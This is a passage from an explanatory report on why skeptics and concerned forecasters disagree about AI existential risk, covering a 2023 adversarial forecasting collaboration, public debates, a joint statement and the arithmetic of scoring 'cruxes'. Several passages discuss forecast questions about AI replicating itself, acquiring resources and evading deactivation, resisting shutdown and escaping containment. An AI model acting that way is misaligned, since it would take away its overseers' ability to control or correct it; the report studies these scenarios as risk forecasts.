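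The definition of existential catastrophe might also account for some of the gap. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the focus on extinction could mislead, because the reader agreed with the concerned group on most things but thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance before 2100, and the median skeptic 1%. That gap is 3.8 in log odds, roughly 30% smaller than the gap on existential catastrophe. So part of the disagreement was about whether anyone would survive, but most of it remains when the question allows for survivors.

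### Whether each side understood the other

In a survey at the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They compared what people wrote about their own side with what their opponents wrote about it, and gave the participants invented names.

The two sets of answers mostly matched. Flint, a skeptic, argued that extinction would require a series of outcomes and that a failure at any step would make it very unlikely. Yael, a concerned participant, summarized the point as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to happen. Both sides also listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of evidence for theories about AI risk.

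In the other direction, Riley, a concerned participant, wrote that there are strong incentives to develop AI whether or not anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Kim, a skeptic, stated the worry more bluntly in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do: "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't (because they aren't)". Blake, another skeptic, complained in the voice of the other side about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

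Two of the skeptics' main arguments were that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough and that there is little reason to think AI would want to harm people. Neither appears as a main argument in the organisers' list of what concerned participants thought skeptics believed, although some individual answers touched on both. The omission of the timing argument matters because the groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years.

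The skeptics also left something out when describing the other side's argument. Concerned participants argued that survival requires many things to go right, so disaster is the default. The skeptics often wrote instead that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. That is a good argument for caution, and a skeptic can accept it without changing any probability estimate. But it does not fully describe the position of the concerned participants, who did not think disaster was so unlikely.

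The survey was also a fairly easy test, because participants had just spent two months with these arguments and the organisers themselves judged how well the answers matched. A harder test would remove the names and ask independent readers to tell real skeptics' answers from their opponents' imitations. The organisers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether it had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some people on each side added that their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

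Participants understood each other much better in some of the recorded discussions than in others. In one forum thread, Flint, a skeptic, said that an AI would need enormous effort to hunt down every human. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked whether it would matter if the task took less than a thousandth of the AI's resources. "It would sway me I agree", Flint replied. Claire, another skeptic, compared humans to ants, which people mostly leave alone but might wipe out if it took almost no effort. Pascal then tried to work out how fast the economy would have to grow before an AI had that much power. Within a few days, they had found a question whose answer would change minds on both sides, though nobody could check it by 2030.

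A thread between Eve, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, went less well. Eve posted an essay about the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that kills everyone to make as many paperclips as possible. She argued that engineers would really ask for many paperclips in a limited time and at a limited cost, so an AI would gain nothing from such extremes. Wesley answered that worried researchers do not rely on this story, and that "the problem isn't them knowing what we meant, it's them caring". He also linked to a paper reporting power-seeking in systems with limited goals.

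Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularization, the training technique the essay relied on. Wesley replied that the paper's results covered the kind of limited goal the essay described. After three days of argument, Eve apologized for the heated tone, and they began to look for a narrower question. Each could have summarized the other's position, but they still disagreed about whether the paper had answered the essay.

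On a call with Wesley, Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, but said that present safeguards did not seem sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that", Wesley said. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those unknown outcomes should be good for humanity, which may have been the center of their disagreement, but the hour was over.

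### Whether more time would have helped

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as causes of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. For these 11 skeptics, the project rules out Scott Alexander's suggestion that people gave low numbers because they had barely encountered the arguments about extinction. The skeptics had read the arguments, questioned experts about them and restated most of them correctly, and their median was still about 1 in 800. But Wesley and Blake had not yet seen why their opponents' beliefs led to particular numbers, which is harder than knowing what those beliefs are.

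Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he knew of no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and that readers should look at the exchanges and judge for themselves. This is a fair answer to critics who would never accept any amount of time as enough. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and the 2023 project could not show what more time does because it had no comparison groups. A group that forecast in April and again in May without talking to the other side would have shown how much of the movement came from the news. The organisers could also have measured what conversation adds by giving some randomly chosen pairs twice as many calls.

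The Forecasting Research Institute thinks several other formats might work better. Participants could meet in person, work together for longer, or do more research of their own. The institute also suggests working with fewer people, chosen because they get on particularly well, and giving each side a team of researchers.

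## Other debates and exchanges between the two sides

The two forecasting studies might have produced more agreement with different participants or a different format. Since 2023, people have debated AI risk in front of audiences and on podcasts, and have written a joint statement. Only some of these exchanges recorded opinions both before and after.

### Live audiences

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 minutes, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments collected from colleagues, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

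*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times.

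The people who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered their estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
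| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to their estimates. Afterwards, people more familiar with it tended to give lower estimates. The event therefore persuaded some newcomers, which opened a gap between their estimates and those of people who knew more. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of hearing mostly one side.

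The "experts" rated their own knowledge, and only two of the ten changed their answers, so the drop in their estimates is weak evidence. The larger pattern is more reliable, but Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and no opponent was on stage. People who had just heard the talk may also have felt some pressure to give a higher number. The survey also provides little evidence about skeptics. The audience started at around 50%, and the lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who went from 4% to 0.1% would have shown no change.

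Four AI researchers debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it, according to the organisers' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023). Beforehand, 67% of the audience supported the resolution, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The official result was a three-point swing to the side against the resolution, according to *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023).

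In a news summary, Munk Debates (2023) describes the 3-point swing as 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but a swing measures only the net change. It would have been the same if 20% had gone one way and 17% the other. The voting system also failed at the end, so the audience voted later by email, and some people may not have voted. Even a reliable vote would have been hard to interpret, because the resolution set no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a threat. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably vote either way. The two opponents of the resolution also held different views, since LeCun expected engineers to keep very capable AI under control, while Mitchell thought such AI was a long way off.

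### Opponents who looked for their disagreements

In April 2025, two widely read publications described very different futures. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

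Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen and two more of the *AI 2027* writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revised until it represented their views. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that:

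- AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but would not if strong AGI came into use within the next decade;
- AI systems might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at chores such as booking a flight in 2029;
- nobody has solved alignment, and AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems;
- developers should face outside audits and say what safety measures they use, and governments should watch for a secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities.

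The two sides came closest to a crux on whether strong AGI would arrive within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in advance that if it did, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful. But they thought strong AGI would take long experience in the real world, which no laboratory could skip, and they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

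They also disagreed about what would keep a very capable system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people could manage AI partly through controls that do not depend on its goals. The other three expected such controls to fail as AI became more superhuman, so they considered alignment essential. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes this among six disputes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Others concern how quickly advanced AI would spread, whether AI progress has strict speed limits, and whether people should prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find.

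Nobody recorded how much anyone's views changed while they wrote the statement. The group may have discovered that they already agreed, much as the most and least worried participants in 2022 turned out to have similar short-run forecasts. Their agreement is still useful to a government, which can require audits without first deciding who is right about 2040. However, their shared forecast already looks too cautious. All five expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By the autumn of 2026, AI was proving mathematical results that leading researchers had sought for decades, though mathematics is only one part of science.

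Kokotajlo has taken part in several such exchanges. In April 2026, he discussed AI regulation with the policy writer Dean Ball in what the host, Liv Boeree, calls an "anti-debate". The two first argued in the usual way, then made the best case for each other's views, attacked their own arguments and looked for a solution that combined both views (Boeree, 2026, *Anti-Debate*).

That November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would start improving itself so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought this more than 50% likely. Erdil put it at 10–20%, and doubted that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long without more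 computing power and data. In log odds, 20% and 50% are 1.4 apart, compared with 5.3 between the groups' final medians in 2023, although the questions differ. Both men thought that even the lower figure was high enough for society to need a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might one day need a treaty.

In the same conversation, Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that this was not his view. He expected people to lose control of AI in a couple of years unless they slowed the companies down substantially. Two people can agree on that and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because one expects governments to act and the other does not. Respondents to the Harvard survey had to assume that nobody would interfere much, which removed this source of disagreement.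 This is one reason not to compare the survey's numbers directly with the forecasts from 2022 and 2023.

Neither of Kokotajlo's debates included forecasts made before and after, so they cannot show whether he or his opponents changed their minds. The participants also already took advanced AI seriously. Patel's guests were far less skeptical than the skeptic who began the 2023 collaboration putting the risk at 1 in 100 million.

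### The kinds of claim in dispute

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) compared opposing arguments without having the opponents debate each other. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values.

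Pairing every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The models then searched for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

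| Kind of premise | Share of premises in arguments about existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Guests mentioned current facts more often than any other kind of premise, but disagreed about them only half as often as their share of premises would suggest. This helps explain why sharing information has not brought the two sides much closer.

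LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures along the way, and expects many well-behaved AI systems to contain any bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, comparing it to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that a single failure could leave people no chance to correct it.

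The categories are not always clear. In this example, the models classed as "factual" the question of whether past countermeasures are evidence about a disaster with no second chance, which is at least as much a question about the future. Disputes over current facts may therefore be even rarer than the table suggests. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but the models could summarize two arguments correctly and still misidentify where they conflict.

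Values are the hardest part to measure because speakers often leave them unstated. The models inferred 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument, and could have missed others. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 collaboration, which gave opponents two months to uncover hidden values, also found little sign of a moral conflict. In debates about AI companions, where people argued about whether an artificial friend can provide real friendship, the same method found that a third of all disagreements were about values. The method can therefore detect conflicts over values, at least when people discuss them fairly openly.

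Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disputes over forecasts and causes more easily than disputes over values. That is true in principle, but some of the causal claims are about machines that nobody has built, so Yampolskiy and LeCun could identify exactly what they disagree about and still have no experiment that would settle it.

### Changes of mind after events

Exchanges between the two sides have informed newcomers and helped opponents identify what they disagree about and which policies they both support. Nobody has yet shown that such exchanges can bring well-informed opponents to similar estimates of the risk, but hardly anyone has measured this outside the two forecasting studies. Some well-informed people have publicly changed their minds about AI, but they attribute much of the change to events. Bengio told the Toronto audience that he had thought superhuman AI was far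 away until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a more recent example. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues dismissed fears of an AI takeover, but said they would panic once AI systems escaped containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize, he wrote that these things had happened, that he would not go back on what he had said, and that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge of his lifetime.

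Kahneman and Treisman found it much harder to keep such promises. But Aaronson is relying on memory, and he also describes a gradual change that began a decade earlier, when an AI system mastered the board game Go. He now thinks the future will mostly revolve around AI, but he is very uncertain how it will turn out and gives no probability of extinction.

In the autumn of 2026, Patel came to expect faster AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He credits the change to both debates with other people and AI's progress in mathematics.

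Patel connects the mathematical results to AI research by arguing that AI does best where it can easily check its results. Mathematics is like that, and so is much of AI research, because developers can measure whether a new method improves a model. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI.

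In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn made it less useful at work. He still thinks so, noting that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot edit his videos. But he now thinks this weakness matters less, because AI that is good mainly at AI research could find ways to remove it.

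These examples cannot show how often events change people's minds, because people who read the same news and kept their views have less reason to write an essay about it. Patel's change of mind was also about when superintelligence will arrive, and the essay gives no probability of catastrophe. An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, so it might raise someone's estimate of the risk, but not necessarily by much. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI at only 1% even when they assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Solving Navier–Stokes also does not resolve Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about how well AI systems would treat us once they were far more numerous and capable than we are, and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's systems is any guide.

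## How to measure whether a question would change minds

Aaronson and his colleagues said years in advance which events would make them panic about AI, but not how much those events would raise their estimate of the risk. The organisers of the 2023 collaboration asked participants to put a number on how much a "yes" to each of 37 questions would change their estimate. They called a question a crux if a "yes" would change the estimate.

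They then scored each crux in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. The value of discrimination is how far the answer should narrow or widen the disagreement between two people.

### What participants had to forecast

For each crux, participants gave three probabilities: the present risk of catastrophe, the chance that the answer to the crux would be yes, and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The organisers calculated the risk if the answer was no:

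risk if no = (present risk − chance of yes × risk if yes) ÷ (1 − chance of yes)

A person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, an imaginary forecaster who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. That possibility accounts for 9.8 of her 20 percentage points (0.35 × 28). The other 10.2 must come from the remaining 65%, so her estimate would fall to 15.7% if it did not (10.2 ÷ 0.65).

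Some mistakes break the same rule. Someone who puts the present risk at 0.1% can't also give a crux a 5% chance of happening and put the risk at 5% if it does, because those two numbers alone imply a present risk of at least 0.25%. The organisers asked people who gave such answers to revise them. Six of the 647 sets of forecasts were still inconsistent, and another seven implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%, which the organisers took to be an error. They dropped all 13. The small number of errors suggests that participants understood the task, although careless forecasts can also be consistent by chance.

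### Value of information

The value of information is based on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The organisers used base-10 logarithms.

Suppose the answer to Alice's crux is yes, and her new estimate of 28% is correct. If the catastrophe happens, her score is better than it would have been at 20%, by log(0.28 ÷ 0.20), or 0.146. If it does not happen, her score is worse by 0.046. She has a 28% chance of the gain and a 72% chance of the loss, so on average she gains 0.0080. Statisticians call this average gain the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

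D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

If the answer is no, moving from 20% to 15.7% gains her 0.0027 on average. The value of information weights the two gains by the chance of each answer:

value of information = chance of yes × D(risk if yes, present risk) + chance of no × D(risk if no, present risk)

For Alice, this is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045.

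To interpret that number, the organisers compared it with the value of a perfect oracle, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice expects a 20% chance of bad news from the oracle, which would gain her 0.699, and an 80% chance of good news, which would gain her 0.097. The probability-weighted average is 0.217, so her crux is worth 2.08% of the oracle. This is about as good as the highest-ranked cruxes among the concerned participants.

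Many cruxes had a value of information of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the project's data and code, gives an example from Eve, a skeptic who put the present risk at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would have killed or injured at least 100 people. Eve's estimate of the risk if both happened was still 3%, so the value of information was zero. A zero can mean that the person considers the question irrelevant, expects large effects in both directions that cancel out, or could not work out the effect in ten minutes.

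### Why low estimates get low scores

Alice can't expect her estimate to rise on average, but the value of information is still positive because it counts movement in both directions.

This constraint is severe for someone with a low estimate. A skeptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to news that would raise the estimate to 1%, and at that maximum, not getting the news would have to lower the estimate to zero. A perfect oracle would be worth 0.0034 to this skeptic and 0.244 to someone at 25%. No question could be worth as much to the skeptic as Alice's fairly ordinary crux is to Alice. The skeptics' low raw scores are therefore partly a mathematical result of their low estimates, not evidence that they had closed their minds.

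Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is about 0.00017 for the first change and 0.0015 for the second, almost nine times as much. Dividing each divergence by the value of the oracle reverses the order, giving 4.9% and 0.8%. The percentages are therefore a better way to compare the two groups.

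On that scale, the skeptics expected to learn at least as much as the concerned participants. Each person's most informative crux was worth a median of 9.5% of the oracle among skeptics and 5.3% among concerned participants. A skeptic whose estimate is 1% would get a score of roughly 9.5% from a crux with a 20% chance of yes, if a yes would raise the estimate to 3.4% and a no would lower it to 0.4%. Both medians are probably too high, because when people answer dozens of questions quickly, the question with the highest score is likely to be one where an error raised it.

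### Value of discrimination

An answer can teach two people a great deal without bringing them closer together. To measure disagreement, the organisers asked how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other was right, and added the two gains. The sum works out as a simple product:

disagreement = gap in probability × gap in log odds

This combines two of the three measures introduced at the start, although the log odds here use base 10, which makes them 2.3 times smaller than the figures in earlier sections. Then:

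value of discrimination = present disagreement − expected disagreement after the answer

A positive value means that the crux is convergent, and a negative value means that it is divergent.

To calculate a pair's expected disagreement, the organisers needed a single probability for the crux, but two people rarely agree on one. They used the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. They did this for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and reported the median pair.

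The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The middle pair by percentage was Blake, a skeptic who gave this a 15% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant who gave it 31.5%. Their odds were 0.176 and 0.460, and the geometric mean of 0.285 corresponds to a probability of 22.17%.

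| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds (base 10) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 2.17 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.30 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 2.09 | 0.401 |
| Expected, at 22.17% | | | 21.7 | 2.13 | 0.466 |

The expected disagreement is 5.35% lower than the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues say the gap would fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but 21.48 is just 22.7 reduced by 5.35%. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, a fall of one percentage point. In log odds, the expected gap shrinks by less than 2%. By any of these measures, the best crux for bringing the two sides together would leave this pair about as far apart as before.

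### Where the expected convergence comes from

Yael had no reason to expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. If we use Yael's own 31.5% probability that the evaluators will find something, Yael's forecast stays at 22.9% on average, Blake's hardly moves, and the expected disagreement rises by 0.2%. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected disagreement falls by almost 10%, because Blake thinks that the evaluators will probably find nothing and that Yael will then worry less. The reported 5.35% reduction is a compromise that matches neither person's expectation.

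A crux cannot be convergent if two people agree on how likely it is. Under their shared probability, neither person's forecast moves on average, so the average gap between them cannot shrink. The organisers' measure of disagreement is a convex function of the two forecasts, so its average over the possible answers cannot be lower than its current value either.

A convergent crux requires people to disagree about the crux itself. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous acceleration in economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They differ because one gives that acceleration a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether the acceleration happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

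The small values for actual cruxes suggest that the participants' disagreement about 2100 does not come down to any one event before 2030, or at least none they thought of. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a very good crux, because if they had one they would already disagree less. Their own growth example shows that this is not always true, since people can disagree a lot because they expect different things to happen in the next few years, and seeing what happens will then settle the disagreement.

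In 2022, the most and least worried participants gave nearly the same forecasts on the short-run questions, so nobody could have expected the answers to bring them much closer, however relevant the questions were. The 2023 questions had a better chance of doing so because the two groups' forecasts differed more on some of them. On the question about the evaluators' findings, for example, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of yes and the median skeptic gave 1%.

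A crux can also be divergent because the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%. Riley would lower that to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates by 2030, and raise it to 33.8% if they had not. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate was close to zero, would not change it in either case. Riley gave a yes a 20% chance and so expected to stay at 30% on average. Claire gave it 1%, which pulls the pooled probability down to 4.8%. The calculation therefore gives a no more weight than Riley would, and the expected disagreement rises by 10.33%.

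Claire's recorded estimate was one in a billion. A skeptic whose starting forecast was the same later said they had meant to type one in a million. Changing Claire's estimate to one in a million makes the expected rise 10.8%, so a similar typing error would hardly affect the result.

The organisers also calculated how much each side should expect the other to learn, by combining one group's possible changes of mind with the other group's probability for the crux. The skeptics' median value of information from the evaluators' findings is about 120 times higher when calculated with the concerned group's probability than with their own, so the concerned participants expected the skeptics to learn much more from those findings than the skeptics themselves expected to. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest the two sides could bet on differences like this.

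### Red flags and green flags

People sometimes use "crux" for anything that would change their mind, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would raise someone's estimate and a "green flag" if it would lower it, regardless of how likely the event is. The table shows group medians. The median starting estimates were 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned participants.

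| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | AI causes two disasters, the later one larger | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Skeptics | Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% |
| Skeptics | Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5% | 0.05% |
| Skeptics | International agreements stop AI research for at least six months | 3% | 0.09% |
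| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% |
| Concerned | Theorists find a solution to alignment that most experts accept | 5% | 2% |
| Concerned | A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10% | 8% |

The earlier of the two disasters must kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the later one must be at least ten times as bad by either standard. Several concerned participants explained the seemingly odd choice of a language model by saying that they cared about the proof. Nobody could provide a proof without understanding how such models work far better than anyone did in 2023.

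Evidence could change the skeptics' minds, since either of their two red flags would raise their median estimate at least tenfold. The value of information is still low because they considered both events very unlikely. Even after two disasters on that scale, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1.3%, about a twentieth of the median concerned participant's initial estimate.

The list of red flags is more useful to a government deciding what should trigger emergency measures, because a rare event can still call for a large response. For judging whether the two sides are likely to agree by 2030, the expected values are more useful.

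### How reliable the conditional forecasts are

All these scores depend on how well people can forecast their own changes of mind. Three subjects appeared as both ten-minute and hour-long questions, with slightly different wording, which allows a rough test of reliability. The table gives medians for each group and, in the last column, for the pairs.

| Subject | Time spent | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes | Expected change in disagreement |
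|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 9% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.32% | −1.0% |
| | 1 hour | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% | +0.9% |
| Evaluators' findings | 10 minutes | 40% | 20% | 1% | 0.25% | −5.7% |
| | 1 hour | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% | −5.4% |
| US policies on AI | 10 minutes | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.10% | +7.1% |
| | 1 hour | 36% | 18% | 50% | 0.10% | −0.05% |

After ten minutes of thought, the concerned group treated the escalating disasters as a red flag, which would raise its median estimate to 37%. After an hour, the group treated them as a green flag, which would lower the median to 17%. Extra thought may not be the only reason for the change, since eight people answered the short version and seven the long one, and the organisers had added clarifications, for instance that drones in the war in Ukraine would not count. The median of the seven answers is also not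 very informative because they were so far apart, with one participant who would have gone to 90% and another to 6%.

The short version of the policy question asked whether the United States would be implementing at least four of 12 proposed policies by 2030, and the median skeptic gave this a 15% chance. The long version required five of the same 12, and the median skeptic gave it 50%, even though five policies cannot be more likely than at least four. The question was one of the most divergent cruxes in the study in its short version, but made almost no difference to the disagreement in its long version.

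The expected fall in disagreement was more stable for the question about the evaluators' findings. It stayed above 5% even though the skeptics' estimate of the risk if the answer is yes quadrupled and the concerned group's estimate of the chance of a yes fell by more than a third. That makes the study's main convergent crux more credible than most of the others, 30 of which received only a ten-minute forecast.

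Chance also affected the rankings, because each group had at most 11 people. To see how much, the organisers drew many random samples from their participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and ranked the cruxes again each time. The concerned group's top few cruxes kept their places fairly well. The skeptics' best crux ranked above any given other crux in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of most of their other cruxes was largely due to chance.

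Even a careful conditional forecast is partly a prediction of one's own behaviour. Kahneman and Treisman changed their minds less than they had said they would. The 2023 results showed signs of the opposite error. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them then lowered their estimates because of regulation or public attention. They did not strictly contradict themselves, since public attention differs from a particular law, but they had not foreseen what would change their minds.

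People's forecasts also depend on why they imagine the answer would be yes. New regulation might make AI safer, but governments might pass it only because AI had become alarming. Someone could therefore be more worried after seeing the regulation without thinking it does any harm. Most participants seem to have reasoned this way, treating the answer as a clue to what the world would be like in 2030, so their forecasts are a poor guide to which policies would help.

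Two people can also have different events in mind. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system that defies a powerful government, and a skeptic may picture a harmless laboratory result that just meets the criteria. They would seem to disagree about what the event means, although they might react the same way to either one. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results raised a similar problem with the evaluators' question. On one interpretation, if a model were built to run on specialised hardware, evading deactivation would be much harder than the other requirements and would take a human team of engineers.

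The organisers asked about one crux at a time, so nobody knows how much several answers together would change minds. Adding up the percentages would be wrong because the answers are related. If evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, it is also more likely that AI can write better AI, so the second discovery would change minds less than it would have alone.

Answers can also matter more together than separately. Suppose two independent cruxes each have a 50% chance of yes, and someone puts the risk at 2% if the answers match and 38% if they differ. This person's estimate is 20% now and would stay there if they learned only one answer, so each crux has a value of information of zero. But learning both answers would move the estimate by 18 percentage points. So although Rosenberg and colleagues found that a single near-term crux accounts for at most about 5–10% of the disagreement, everything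 that happens by 2030 could together have a much larger effect.

The organisers could test some of this before 2100. When the cruxes resolve, they could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare them with the ones those people predicted in 2023. They would need to allow for other events since then, but they could at least see whether people's estimates had moved in the direction those people expected.

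## Near-term questions and what events since 2023 have shown

The 2023 participants picked cruxes that would mostly have answers by 2030. One has already been effectively answered, though not formally resolved, and the short-run questions from the 2022 tournament have started to resolve.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Many of the roughly 250 ideas came from the calls between opponents and from forum threads on subjects such as policy and robotics. The organisers also considered ideas that AI experts had proposed for another of the institute's projects. They turned 33 of the ideas into questions for a ten-minute forecast, then reworded some of the most promising questions more strictly for an hour-long forecast.

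Three of the four hour-long questions were the reworded ones compared in the previous section. The fourth was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. It is the only one of the 37 questions that does not resolve by about 2030.

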